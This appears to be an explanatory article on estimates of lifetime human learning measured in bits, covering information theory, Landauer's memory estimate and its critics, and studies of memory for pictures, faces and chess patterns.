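# Estimates of how much information humans learn over a lifetime

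## What it means to count learned information in bits

Estimates of lifetime human learning are attempts to measure, in bits, how much information a person gains from experience and retains. Engineers use the bit to measure computer files and data sent over telephone lines; eight bits make a byte, and eight million bits make a megabyte. Psychologists, linguists and neuroscientists have used very different evidence and reached widely different figures.

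Near the low end, the cognitive scientists Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated an adult's knowledge of English at 12.5 million bits. The psychologist Thomas Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that a normal adult remembers roughly a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, in total. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, multiplied about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, by 5 bits for the strength of each. The result was 500 trillion bits, or tens of terabytes, which is 40 million times the figure for English. Much of the gap exists because the figure for English covers one kind of knowledge, while the synapse figure covers everything the brain's tissue could hold if every connection were free to vary. Zheng and Meister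 call their figure a vast overestimate of what a brain can store.

Landauer hoped his number would help answer practical questions, such as "How much would a robot need to know to match a person?" People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on what humans want, are interested more narrowly in how long a value specification has to be. A value specification is a description of what humans value that is complete enough for an AI system to act on. If people learn part of their values, the argument goes, then the amount they learn limits how long a description of that part has to be.

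### Bits, entropy and description length

The bit comes from communications engineering. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon ignored the meaning of messages and considered only how many different messages a sender could have chosen. The more possible messages there are, the more the receiver learns when one arrives. Shannon measured this amount with a logarithm and took the word "bit" from his colleague J. W. Tukey. A person gains one bit by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. Each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities, so two bits settle a choice among four and three bits a choice among eight.

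If a friend picks a novel at random from a library of 1,000, learning which one she picked gives you log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of information. You could get the same information by asking ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions. If she picks two novels independently, there are a million possible outcomes, and learning both picks gives you about 20 bits. The logarithm is convenient because it lets us add the bits from independent choices instead of multiplying the numbers of possibilities.

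Now suppose the friend has predictable taste. Nine times in ten she takes the current bestseller, and the other 999 books share the remaining tenth of her choices equally. An outcome with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so news of the bestseller is worth only 0.15 bits, while news of any particular obscure novel is worth 13.3. Entropy is the average over all outcomes, weighted by how often each occurs:

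*H* = Σ *p* log₂(1/*p*)

Here that comes to (0.9 × 0.15) + (0.1 × 13.3), or about 1.5 bits. The library still has 1,000 books, but the choice has lost most of its information because anyone who knows the friend can usually guess it. Written English is also predictable. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character would carry 4.75 bits. But E is far more common than Q, TH is far more common than XP, and the earlier part of a sentence makes the next character easier to guess. Zheng and Meister report that the true figure is about 1 bit per character.

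Mutual information is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a friend picks one of 1,024 books at random and announces the title. Before the announcement, her listener has 10 bits of uncertainty about the choice. If a month later the listener remembers only that it was one of eight books by a certain author, 3 bits of uncertainty remain, so the listener's memory carries 7 bits about the choice. Mollica and Piantadosi treat language learning this way throughout. They estimate how uncertain a child is before hearing any of the language and how uncertain an adult is, and count the difference as learned.

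The same subtraction works for memories that are sometimes wrong. If true and false are equally common, someone who answers true-or-false questions with 90 percent accuracy provides 0.53 bits of information per question. This is less than 0.9 bits because nobody can tell in advance which answers are wrong. At 50 percent accuracy, the answers provide no information.

Entropy is a property of a source of messages, not of any single message. A sender who will transmit one of exactly two novels has an entropy of at most 1 bit, however long the novels are. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov considered this a gap. He wrote that Shannon's measure suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but he could not see how to apply it to the information in a novel. In the 1960s he, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed measuring the information in an object by the length of the shortest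 computer program that prints it and then halts. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) compares this measure with Shannon's.

More loosely, the description length of a thing is the length in bits of the shortest description from which a given receiver can reconstruct it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very short description ("01, half a million times"), whereas a million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the list of results. The idea is useful even when the shortest description is unknown, because the length of any description that works is an upper limit on the length of the shortest. The two measures agree where both apply. Grünwald and Vitányi show that the average description length of a source's messages equals its entropy, give or take a constant that does not depend on the message.

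Description length depends on what the receiver already knows, and conditional description length takes that knowledge into account. *On Empirical Entropy* (2011) defines it formally as the length of the shortest input from which a standard computer, given *y* as auxiliary information, outputs *x*. A table of every product up to 100 × 100 has 10,000 entries, but a receiver who can multiply needs only the instruction to fill it in. Kolmogorov's own example was the translation of a novel, described to a receiver who has the original. A fact that follows from what someone already knows takes almost no additional bits to describe. For example, if a person knows that Anna is older than Ben and Ben is older than Clara, "Anna is older than Clara" adds no information. Adding up the separate description lengths of everything a person knows therefore gives too large a total.

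### Four quantities in one reader

At five characters a word and 1 bit a character, a novel of 100,000 words comes to 500,000 bits, or a little over 60 kilobytes. Zheng and Meister give ordinary reading speeds of 28 to 45 characters a second, so reading the novel takes about four hours.

Her senses take in far more than the text in that time. An eye has 6 million cones, the light receptors that handle daylight and colour, and Zheng and Meister calculate that each can transmit about 270 bits a second. They round the total sensory input to a billion bits a second, which comes to some 14 trillion bits over four hours. Nearly all of it is about things other than the text, such as the grain of the paper, the glare of the lamp and the position of her thumb.

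She takes in the part of this that helps her follow the story. That can't be much more than the 500,000 bits in the text, and it is less if she skips parts. The rate at which a person takes in or acts on task-relevant information is called throughput. Hers is about 35 bits a second, which is fairly high. Zheng and Meister find that most human activities run nearer to 10.

Retained information is whatever the experience has left in the reader that can still affect her performance, even if she cannot recite any of it. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, notes that the experiments Landauer analysed often used true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, on which even a vague memory helps. He reports that people in those experiments retained about 2 bits per second of study. If that rate holds for novels, our reader retains around 29,000 bits, or about 6 percent of the text. The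 experimenters tested people after delays of minutes to days, so the figure after ten years would presumably be much lower.

Storage capacity is the most her brain could hold, and reading the book does not change it. By Zheng and Meister's figure of 500 trillion bits, she would have room for a billion such novels, letter for letter, but this does not show that she has filled that room. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly because their brains' capacity is so much larger than what they store.

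These quantities are easy to confuse. Merkle traces an estimate of 10²⁰ bits, which circulated as a figure for human memory, to John von Neumann's calculation of all the nerve impulses that a brain conducts in a lifetime. That calculation counts the signals a brain transmits, whether or not it stores them.

These quantities still constrain one another. The reader cannot retain more about the book than she took in from it, or more than her brain can hold. So measured throughput multiplied by the length of a life gives an upper limit on what a person has learned, and so does a count of synapses. Estimating the actual amount requires testing what people remember, or working out what they must know to do what they do.

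### What the learner already knew, and how exact the memory has to be

Even with the quantity fixed, the count depends on a baseline, which is what the learner already knew or could have guessed. The earlier figure of 0.53 bits per true-or-false question assumed that the reader would have been at chance without the book. She would probably have done better, because anyone who has read a few similar novels can guess that the charming stranger is after the money. Suppose that people who have never opened the book get 70 questions out of 100 right, and she gets 90. Their uncertainty is 0.88 bits per question and hers is 0.47, so the book has taught her 0.41 bits per question. That is 41 bits over the whole test, compared with 53 if we assume she started at chance. Merkle reports that Landauer used some experiments of this design. The experimenters compared people who had seen the material with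 people who had not, and counted only the difference as memory.

For a whole lifetime there is no such comparison group, so the baseline becomes a theoretical choice. What a person is born with does not count as learned, but researchers disagree about what that includes. Mollica and Piantadosi's estimates for word meanings show how much this can matter. If children are born with all 40,000 concepts that an adult has words for, which is the extreme view, they only have to learn which word goes with which concept, and that takes about 550,000 bits. If they instead have to locate each meaning in a space of possible meanings, Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess is 12 million bits. The two estimates also use different methods, so the baseline may not explain the whole twentyfold difference.

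The other choice is precision. Shannon's original problem was to reproduce a message "either exactly or approximately", and the approximate version takes fewer bits. Remembering which quarter of a 400-page book contains the trial scene takes 2 bits, and remembering the exact page takes nearly 9. Every doubling of precision adds a bit. Knowing the whole novel by heart takes 500,000 bits. Most people who say they remember a novel mean something close to a 300-word account of the plot, which takes about 1,500 bits at the same rate per character.

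English speakers know that "dog" is more common than "accordion", but the number of bits this kind of knowledge takes depends on how finely they distinguish word frequencies. Sorting words into common and rare takes 1 bit per word, while distinguishing 1,024 levels of frequency takes 10, so the total for a vocabulary of 40,000 words could be 40,000 bits or 400,000. To estimate how many levels people distinguish, Mollica and Piantadosi asked 251 people which of two words was more frequent. The error rate suggested about four levels, or 2 bits per word.

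Without a test for which differences count, the number of bits has no natural limit. Zheng and Meister point out that recording a person's movements in microns instead of centimetres raises the entropy of the behaviour, and finer instruments will raise it further. They solve this by specifying a task. For a typist copying a manuscript, they count hitting a different key as a different action, but treat hitting the same key after 92 milliseconds instead of 91 as noise. This works well for typing, but a lifetime's memory serves no single task. Anyone estimating it has to decide which differences in what a person remembers to count, and two careful people could decide differently.

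## Landauer's estimate from learning and forgetting experiments

In 1666 the natural philosopher Robert Hooke tried to work out how much his memory could store. As Westbury (2015) recounts in *On Counting Wisps*, Hooke estimated how fast he could think and multiplied that rate by his lifespan. In modern units, his estimate was 2 billion bits for himself and 100 million for the average person.

Landauer did a similar multiplication three centuries later, but he took the rate from experiments. He worked at Bell Communications Research, which had close ties to the laboratory where Shannon had studied telephone lines. Merkle explains that Landauer treated memory as another such line, carrying information from the past to the future. An experimenter knows what went into the line and can test what comes out without knowing how the brain stores it.

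Landauer wanted only the right order of magnitude. He hoped to learn, for example, whether the brain's unit of storage was more likely to be a molecule, a synapse or a whole cell, and an answer wrong by a factor of three would still help. He made estimates from the rates at which people gain and lose memories, and from the amount an adult has to know to perform as adults do. Both approaches gave totals of around a billion bits.

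### What one reading leaves behind

To measure memory for prose, Landauer removed random words from a passage and asked people to guess them. *Information content of human intelligence and life* (Smith, 2006) reports that people who had never seen the passage correctly guessed 48 percent of the missing words, while people who had already read the complete text guessed 63 percent. The first group's score is the baseline because it shows how many words people could guess from their knowledge of English and the neighbouring words.

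Landauer converts a reader's chance of guessing a word, *p*, into bits with the formula log₂(1/*p*). Learning a word gives her log₂(1/0.48), or 1.06 bits, if she has a 48 percent chance of guessing it, but only 0.67 bits if she has a 63 percent chance. The earlier reading must have supplied the difference of 0.39 bits, or log₂(63/48). Landauer's readers covered about three words a second, so they were storing about 1.2 bits a second.

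Three words a second is slow compared with the ordinary reading speeds that Zheng and Meister give, which come to between six and nine words a second. Faster readers would presumably remember less about each word, so the number of bits per second might not change much, but the experiment can't show this.

For pictures, Landauer calculated 2.3 bits a second from tests in which people had to recognise what they had seen. This is close to the figure for prose, although a photograph takes up far more space on a computer than a sentence does. A recognition test measures only memory for details that help a person tell an old picture from a new one. Someone can recognise a photograph of a beach by its red umbrella without remembering how many people were in the water. If the new pictures had been near-copies of the old ones, people would have needed to remember more detail to pass, and they might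 have been able to.

Landauer also analysed experiments with single words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. Merkle gives a figure of 2 bits a second for all of them, but Smith's range of 1 to 3 fits the two results above better. Different experimenters ran these studies with very different materials, so the rough agreement suggests that the limit lies more in the learner than in the material. Some of the agreement may come from the way psychologists design memory tests. A test is useless if everybody remembers everything or nobody remembers anything, so experimenters choose presentation times that produce scores in between.

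### From two bits a second to a lifetime

A person who lives for 70 years and is awake for 16 hours a day has about 1.5 billion waking seconds. At 2 bits a second, that person would learn 3 billion bits if they never forgot anything. Smith gives Landauer's result for this step as 2 billion, but the difference hardly matters in an estimate this rough.

To allow for forgetting, suppose that a person learns *r* bits every second and loses a fixed fraction *k* of everything they currently remember. If they remember *S* bits, the total changes by *r* − *kS* bits a second. A young child has little to forget, so the total grows at nearly the full rate. As *S* increases, forgetting takes back more of each second's learning, and growth would stop altogether at *r*/*k*, where the person forgets as fast as they learn. Someone who starts with nothing has, after *T* waking seconds,

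*S* = (*r*/*k*)(1 − e^(−*kT*))

Landauer estimated *k* at 10⁻⁹, meaning that a person loses a billionth of their memory each second. With *r* at 2 bits a second, the ceiling *r*/*k* is 2 billion bits. Over 1.5 billion waking seconds, a person reaches 78 percent of that ceiling, or 1.55 billion bits (a little under 200 megabytes). By the same formula, they would have about 0.7 billion bits at age 20 and 1.1 billion at 40. Landauer's rounded answer of a billion bits is well within the error of this calculation.

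Doubling the learning rate *r* doubles the total, but changing *k* does not have a proportional effect. The table gives lifetime totals in billions of bits for learning rates across Smith's range.

| Learning rate *r* (bits per second) | No forgetting | *k* = 10⁻¹⁰ | *k* = 10⁻⁹ | *k* = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.39 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.79 | 1.55 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 4.50 | 4.18 | 2.33 | 0.30 |

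If Landauer overestimated forgetting, the true total is at most twice his estimate, because a person can't retain more than they learned. If he underestimated forgetting by a factor of ten, the true total is about an eighth of his estimate.

The value of *k* is also the least reliable number in the calculation. Smith reports that Landauer was uneasy about how crude it was and suspected a large error. At a loss rate of a billionth per waking second, a person would take 33 years to lose half of what they remember and would lose 0.04 percent in the first week, which no memory test could detect. To measure *k*, an experimenter therefore has to test people years after they learned something and be sure they haven't come across it since.

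People forget much faster than this in the days after they read a book. The formula has no separate term for that early loss, so *r* must include only what survives it. But some of the tests took place only minutes after learning. If two-thirds of what people remember after ten minutes is gone a month later, and the slow rate of loss applies from then on, only about 0.7 of the 2 bits a second lasts, and the lifetime total is half a billion bits.

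Landauer's other method estimates how much an adult must remember to do the things that adults use their memories for, without using rates of learning or forgetting. Smith's argument about the game of twenty questions gives an idea of whether a billion bits is a reasonable answer. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2²⁰, or about a million, possibilities, and Smith infers from the fact that the game is playable that people know and can name about a million concepts. A billion bits would allow 1,000 bits for each concept, which is the information in about 200 words of English prose. That seems reasonable for a concept like "dog", though generous for a simpler one like "doorstop".

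Landauer returned to the problem in a 2002 conference talk. Westbury, who was in the audience, recalls an estimate of 400 million bits, or 50 megabytes, for a person's knowledge of words. Westbury has forgotten the details of the method, and he thought the figure implausibly low. It is nonetheless 32 times Mollica and Piantadosi's figure for English. For a vocabulary of 40,000 words, it works out to 10,000 bits per word, compared with their best guess of 300 bits per word for meanings.

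Landauer's totals with and without forgetting use the same learning rate and lifespan, so they will agree closely unless forgetting is fast. The estimate from adult performance is the only independent check on them.

### Whether a success rate can measure information

Smith, whose essay is self-published, thinks that Landauer's conversion from success rates to bits is wrong, because a success rate measures how often a person's first guess is right but not how many other words they were considering when it was wrong. Smith imagines a text in which half the missing words are obvious and each of the others could be any of 64 words. Readers would guess about half of the words correctly, so Landauer's rule would give about 1 bit per word. The true average is 3 bits, because the obvious words carry no information and the others carry 6 bits each.

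A simple model shows how much this matters for Landauer's experiment. Suppose that whenever a reader's first guess is wrong, the missing word is equally likely to be any of *n* other words. Having read the passage before then removes about 0.05 + 0.15 log₂ *n* bits of uncertainty per word. Most of this comes from the additional 15 percent of words that the reader now gets right without having to search the *n* alternatives. The gain is 0.4 bits, Landauer's figure, if *n* is 5, and 1.5 bits if *n* is 1,000. Landauer's rule therefore gives the right answer only if a reader who guesses wrongly has about five words left to choose from, which seems too few for ordinary English prose.

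Smith's own correction is 1.5 bits per word. He starts from an experiment by Cover and King in which people gambled on how a text would continue. It gave 1.3 bits per character, or about 7 bits per word. Smith raises this to 10 because he thinks the book they used was unusually predictable, then multiplies by 15 percent. At three words per second, the result is 4.5 bits per second. He prefers 6, reasoning that hard-to-guess words are probably longer than average. He concludes that a person remembers about 10 billion bits, ten times Landauer's total.

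His numbers don't quite support a factor of ten. A rate of 6 bits a second is five times Landauer's 1.2, though he says it is more than an order of magnitude higher. With the forgetting formula, 6 bits a second gives a lifetime total of 4.7 billion bits, not 10 billion.

Ten bits per word also looks high. At the 1 bit per character that Zheng and Meister report, a five-letter word carries 5 bits. In the simple model, that corresponds to about 200 alternatives and a gain of 1.2 bits per word. Readers would then store 3.6 bits a second, for a lifetime total of 2.8 billion bits. Even this may be too high, because Landauer's readers could see the words after each gap as well as those before it, which made their task easier than predicting the next word. So Smith is right about the method, but for prose the correction is probably closer to a factor of three than to ten.

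The visible words cause a second problem, which works in the other direction. Suppose someone remembers that a passage describes a shipwreck. If the text around the gaps mentions waves, lifeboats and a broken mast, people who have never read the passage will work this out too, and she will get no credit for remembering it. If fewer words were visible, the difference in scores between people who had read the passage and people who hadn't might be larger.

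Smith recommends repeating the experiments with both groups betting on the missing words. Their stakes would show how likely they thought each possible word was, so the experimenter could calculate the uncertainty directly.

Random digits also avoid the problem, since nobody can guess them from context. Each digit carries log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Smith describes tests of Rajan Mahadevan, who once memorised 31,811 digits of pi. Mahadevan learned grids of random digits at one digit every 1.5 to 5.8 seconds, or 0.6 to 2.2 bits a second. Ordinary people took four or five times as long and made more mistakes, which works out at roughly 0.1 to 0.5 bits a second. These tests demanded exact recall of meaningless material, and people may well store more from a story. Still, the results make it hard to believe that 5 or 6 bits a second is a general rate of human learning.

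### What the experiments left out

Landauer used only materials that people read, look at or listen to. Merkle points out that Landauer didn't measure how many bits a person learns when learning to ride a bicycle. He also left out working memory, which holds a telephone number while someone dials it, but this is too small to affect a lifetime total. Perceptual learning is a more serious omission. A baby learns to distinguish the sounds of its language, and a radiologist learns to see a tumour where other people see a grey smudge. Neither would show up in a test of remembered sentences or pictures.

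If motor and perceptual learning together add another 2 bits a second, the lifetime total doubles. To multiply it by ten, they would have to add 18 bits a second throughout waking life, which is more than the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister find for most human activities. However, Zheng and Meister's figure covers only information that people use in a task. A baby's visual system may learn a good deal from its surroundings when the baby isn't trying to do anything, and we can't estimate how much from Landauer's data.

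The estimate may also be too high. The people in the experiments were paying attention to new material, and the calculation assumes that everyone learns at the same rate for 16 hours a day. People spend much of an ordinary day doing things they have done hundreds of times before, such as brushing their teeth or driving to work. If someone learns 2 bits a second for four hours a day and nothing for the other 12, their average is 0.5 bits a second and their lifetime total is about 0.4 billion bits.

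Since lessons overlap, the total may also count some facts twice, as when someone reads two articles about the same election.

### What people remember and what they could store

*Cognitive Science*, which had published Landauer's paper, printed a response by L. Hunter, *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988). Hunter began by calling the estimate "deeply flawed". Smith, who had his own objections to Landauer's estimate, considered Hunter's response very poor and complained that it missed all of them. In the same issue, Landauer insisted on the distinction made in the title of his article, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

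That distinction matters because memory tests don't measure how much storage the brain uses for each bit of useful information. Smith gives the example of a brain that uses ten bits of storage for every bit that helps its owner guess a missing word. A person with a billion bits of memory would then use ten billion bits of storage, and their scores on Landauer's tests would be the same. The brain has far more than a billion synapses, but that doesn't count against Landauer's estimate. However, the distinction doesn't answer Smith's main criticism, that Landauer miscalculated what people remember.

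Landauer had encouraged the confusion somewhat. In 1986 he presented his estimate as a guide to the storage that computers would need to mimic human performance, which makes it sound like an estimate of capacity. Merkle concluded from it that a machine with human abilities might need little more hardware than people already had in 1988, if they knew how to organise it. That condition is demanding, because a machine that stores knowledge less compactly than Landauer counted it would need more space, and we can't tell from his experiments how much more.

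Smith would have preferred a study of capacity, and he criticises Landauer for testing only ordinary people. He thinks people with exceptional memories give a better idea of what the brain can do. His most dramatic example is a 23-year-old teacher known as Elizabeth. She reportedly studied a picture of a million random dots with one eye, for three periods of three minutes. Four hours later she looked at a second picture with the other eye and combined the two in her mind. She then described a three-dimensional figure visible only to someone who sees both pictures at once.

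Smith calculates that if Elizabeth could do this every 15 minutes, 13 hours a day for 50 years, and never lost a picture, her memory would hold 10¹³ bits, 10,000 times Landauer's estimate. But the calculation assumes she could keep almost a million pictures, and the tests involved only a few. Smith also admits that she might have needed to remember only 1 percent of the dots, because the hidden figures were simple shapes such as a T. Even if he is right about her, how much an exceptional brain can store is weak evidence of how much a normal adult remembers.

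### Inflated versions of Landauer's figure

Several later texts attribute much larger numbers to Landauer. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (Knight, 2025) credits him with an estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ bits, based on measurements of human learning and memory. Landauer did use such measurements, but his estimate was about 10⁹ bits, so Knight's figure is 10,000 to 100,000 times too large. Knight also dates Landauer's paper to 2001, but gives the volume and page numbers of the 1986 article.

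The error affects Knight's argument. He multiplies the number of neurons by 7,000 synapses each and 4.7 bits per synapse to get a storage capacity of 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bits, then says that Landauer's independent analysis agrees with calculations of this kind. Landauer's actual figure is almost three million times smaller. Even a matching figure couldn't have confirmed the calculation, because Landauer estimated how much people remember, while Knight calculated how much the brain could hold.

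*Long-Term Memory*, a slide on a University of Central Arkansas website, cites Landauer's 1986 paper for a range of "1000 billion to 1,000,000 billion bits". The bottom of that range is 1,000 times his estimate and the top is a million times. Both mistakes may have come from confusing Landauer's result with the hardware estimates that writers often set beside it. Merkle, for instance, mentions counts of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses just before introducing Landauer's work. Converting to bytes quickly exposes the error, since Landauer's billion bits would fit on a compact disc several times over, while even the lowest of these misquoted figures would fill 125 gigabytes.

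## Counting remembered pictures, faces and expert patterns

Landauer's best-known estimate depends on how fast people learn and forget. Another approach is to count the things a person can recognise, estimate how many bits are needed to tell each one from the things it could be mistaken for, and multiply the two numbers.

Both numbers are uncertain. Nobody can list everything they would recognise, and the bits per item depend on how similar the alternatives are.

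### Pictures seen once

Standing (1973), in *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, showed students sets of up to 10,000 photographs, for five seconds each. The largest set took five days. Five students then looked at 160 pairs, each with one old picture and one new one, and wrote down which looked more familiar. On average, they got 27.2 pairs wrong, a score of 83 percent.

A student who has forgotten a picture still has an even chance of picking it from the pair, so 27.2 wrong guesses imply about 27.2 correct ones. Subtracting both from the 160 pairs leaves 105.6, or 66 percent. Standing concluded that the students remembered about 6,600 of the 10,000 pictures.

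He found no sign of a limit. As the sets grew, people remembered a smaller fraction of the pictures but more of them in total. He calculated that someone who saw a million especially striking pictures, such as a dog with a pipe in its mouth, would remember 731,400. But nobody in his experiments had seen more than 1,000 such pictures.

The new pictures came at random from the same collection as the old ones, so they usually looked very different. A student could often choose correctly by remembering only a picture's general subject, such as a wedding. Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008), in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*, made the choice harder. Fourteen adults looked at photographs of 2,500 objects, for three seconds each, in a 5.5-hour session. Ten minutes later they took a test of 300 pairs.

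Participants chose correctly 92.5 percent of the time when the new object was of a kind they hadn't seen, 87.6 percent when it was another example of the same kind, and 87.2 percent when it was the same object in a different state or pose, such as a door that was now open. They hadn't known which objects the test would include or which details would matter.

### From test scores to bits per picture

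To convert these scores into bits, Brady and colleagues extended a method of Landauer's. Suppose that memory gives every picture a random label *b* bits long, so that there are 2^*b* possible labels. A new picture also gets a random label. If that label matches none of the *n* labels in memory, the person knows that the picture is new and chooses correctly. If it matches one, the person has to guess. The proportion of correct choices is then

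*p* = ½ + ½(1 − 1/2^*b*)^*n*

A score of 92 percent leaves 8 percent errors. If people guess whenever a new picture's label matches one already in memory, and half of those guesses are wrong, such matches must occur 16 percent of the time. With 2,500 pictures in memory, that requires about 14,000 possible labels, or 13.8 bits per label.

The other two scores show how much people remembered beyond the kind of object. In these tests, the new picture can be confused only with the one remembered object of that kind. A score of 87.5 percent implies that their labels match 25 percent of the time, which means there are four possible labels, or 2 bits. Brady and colleagues add 2 bits for the specific example and 2 for its state, for a total of 17.8 bits per object. For 2,500 objects, that is 44,500 bits, or less than 6 kilobytes.

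Most of the 13.8 bits come from the number of pictures in the experiment. If labels had a fixed length, the formula should give the same number of bits for large and small sets. Landauer got about 10 bits from experiments with 20 and with 400 pictures. But Standing's scores for ordinary photographs give 10 bits for a set of 20, 11.9 for 1,000 and 14.6 for 10,000. His students' scores fell only from 99 to 83 percent as the set grew 500-fold, and the formula can fit those scores only with longer labels. With 10-bit labels, it predicts that the students would have been guessing on the largest set.

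Multiplying 13.8 bits by 2,500 pictures also gives too high a total, because it counts the order of the labels, and recognising the pictures doesn't require remembering that order. Specifying which 2,500 of the 14,000 labels are in memory takes fewer than 10,000 bits, or about 4 per picture. Adding the 4 bits of detail brings this to about 8 bits per picture, or about 20,000 for the whole set.

The slides ran for about 11,000 seconds, including repeats and pauses, so people stored 1.8 bits a second by the lower count and 4 by the higher one. Landauer's rate for pictures, 2.3 bits a second, is between the two.

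### Why the test shows only part of the memory

A two-choice answer gives an experimenter at most 1 bit, and only 0.46 bits at 87.5 percent accuracy. In another experiment, Standing had four people look at 100 pictures for two seconds each. Two days later he asked them to find one of those pictures in a sequence of up to 32 pictures. They succeeded 92 percent of the time with the longest sequences, which requires about 4.2 bits of information.

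Testing memory for other details can also raise the estimate. In *Spatial and temporal massive memory in humans*, Wolfe, Wick and colleagues (2023) used photographs from the 2008 experiment and showed each object in one square of a 49-square grid. After seeing 300 objects, people recognised over 80 percent correctly. Many could also place 100 or more within one square of the right location, after an allowance for chance. Narrowing 49 squares to nine takes 2.4 bits, so 100 correct locations add about 240 bits, or less than 1 bit per object across all 300 objects.

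These additional bits count in full only if the details are independent. Brady and colleagues warn that someone who remembers an object's state may be able to work out its orientation. If half of what people remembered about the example and the state was the same information, the researchers' total would fall from 17.8 bits to 16.8. *Real-world objects are not stored in holistic representations in visual working memory* (2021) reports evidence that people store different features of an object at least partly independently, which supports adding some of the bits.

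The estimate would be much lower for things that look alike, so we can't assume that a person stores 8 or 18 bits about every door they walk past. When Wolfe and colleagues used 200 faces or 200 doors instead of varied objects, accuracy on the final test was 61 percent for faces and 55 percent for doors, where guessing would give 50. An earlier experiment had found about 85 percent accuracy for 400 doors. But *False memories when viewing overlapping scenes* (2022) reports that accuracy fell by 20 percent when the experimenters removed the details around the doors. People had apparently recognised some of the doors by their surroundings.

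### How long the detail lasts

A test given ten minutes after a slide show doesn't measure what people will remember in ten years. Standing tested students' memory for some pictures up to four days after they saw them and found no decline, but that is still a short delay. *Implicit effect of visual long-term memory for nonverbal objects on recognition judgment* (2025) extends the delay to about three weeks, using unfamiliar objects that people found hard to recall consciously. Memory still affected their judgments, but this doesn't show that they kept the fine detail.

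Longer studies usually test things that people spent months or years learning. Conway, Cohen and Stanhope (1991), in *On the Very Long-Term Retention of Knowledge Acquired Through Formal Education*, tested 373 former students of a cognitive psychology course, up to about ten years after they finished it. Their memory for names and concepts declined for three years and then levelled off above chance. Under the formula based on Landauer's forgetting rate, people lose the same fraction of what remains every year, so their memory never levels off in this way.

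The psychologist Ulric Neisser thought such plateaus might occur because people keep a general outline of a subject and use it to reconstruct the details. Someone who remembers the main idea of a theory can answer several questions about it correctly without storing each answer. If so, adding up bits for every correct answer would count the same outline several times and overestimate the total.

Failing a memory test doesn't prove that the information is gone. In *Two case studies of very long-term retention* (2021), Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues tested a co-author, Richard Atkinson, on lists of adjectives he had memorised for his doctoral research 67 years earlier. He didn't realise that the words came from his dissertation, but as he relearned them, he correctly anticipated an average of 2.9 words in the original order and 1.6 in a scrambled order. This is one person's result and could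 be chance, but a recognition test would probably have missed any memory he had.

### Five thousand faces

Familiar faces are better evidence of lasting memory. Conway and colleagues describe a 1975 study of 392 people who had left high school up to 47 years before. Participants recognised about 90 percent of their classmates' faces for the first 15 years, and recognition declined markedly only after 35 years. But they had seen their classmates for years rather than three seconds, and may have seen some of them since.

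*How many faces do people know?* (Jenkins, Dowsett and Burton, 2018) tested 25 students at two Scottish universities to estimate how many faces people know in total. Each student spent an hour listing faces they knew personally and another listing famous faces. A description such as "school janitor" was enough if they didn't know the name. On average, they listed 362 personal acquaintances and 290 famous people.

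Participants were still adding people when the time ran out, but at a slowing rate. Jenkins and colleagues extended the trend until that rate reached zero, which gave 549 acquaintances and 395 famous people, or 944 faces in all.

People can recognise many faces that they wouldn't think of listing. The researchers therefore showed the students two photographs of each of 3,441 public figures, and counted a face as known only if a student recognised both. Students recognised 4.62 faces in this collection for every one they had recalled. Applying this ratio to the 944 faces gave a final average of 4,240, which the researchers rounded up to 5,000. Individual estimates ranged from 1,031 to 8,579.

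The weakest step is applying the ratio for famous people to personal acquaintances. If the students had already recalled every acquaintance they would recognise, the average would be only about 2,400. But their average age was 24, and older people may know more faces. Neither problem is likely to change the estimate by a factor of ten. People with face blindness, however, may recognise very few faces. *This condition impacts every aspect of my life* (2025) surveyed 29 people with the lifelong form, who thought they could reliably recognise a median of seven faces.

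The number of bits needed per face depends on how many strangers a person has to tell it from. If each face had a random 15-bit label, there would be 32,768 possible labels, and about one stranger in seven would match one of the 5,000 faces a person knows, which is surely too many false alarms. With 50 bits, there would be over 100,000 labels for every person alive, so false matches would almost never happen. At 15 to 50 bits each, 5,000 faces take 75,000 to 250,000 bits, or 9 to 31 kilobytes.

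### Chess patterns

Chess masters can glance at a position from a game and reconstruct it from memory, although their general memory is ordinary. Simon and Gilmartin (1972), in *A Simulation of Memory for Chess Positions*, tried to estimate how many patterns this requires. They used a computer program, MAPP, that stored positions by identifying familiar groups of pieces, or chunks.

According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, the program focused on a prominent piece and tried to recognise the pieces around it as a chunk. If it succeeded, it stored a symbol for that chunk in a short-term memory with room for seven symbols. It could then use the symbols to reconstruct positions with 73 percent accuracy.

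MAPP simulated a good amateur, so Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated to a master's performance and estimated 10,000 to 100,000 chunks. Later writers often simplified this range to 50,000. The estimate depends partly on whether the same group of pieces elsewhere on the board counts as a new chunk. Later experiments suggest that it does, because players remembered positions less well when experimenters mirrored them.

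*Chess as a Behavioral Model* (2013), a review of a book by Eliot Hearst and John Knott, gives a later range of 50,000 to 100,000 features of positions, together with the responses a player associates with them. There are 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, so a piece and its location take log₂ 768, or 9.6 bits. If each feature is a group of four pieces, it takes 38 bits, or 34 if their order doesn't matter. Choosing a response from about 30 legal moves adds 5 bits to the 34, so each pattern takes 39 bits and the full set takes 2 to 4 million. A more compact code would use fewer, since many arrangements almost never occur in real games.

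### Why the totals are small

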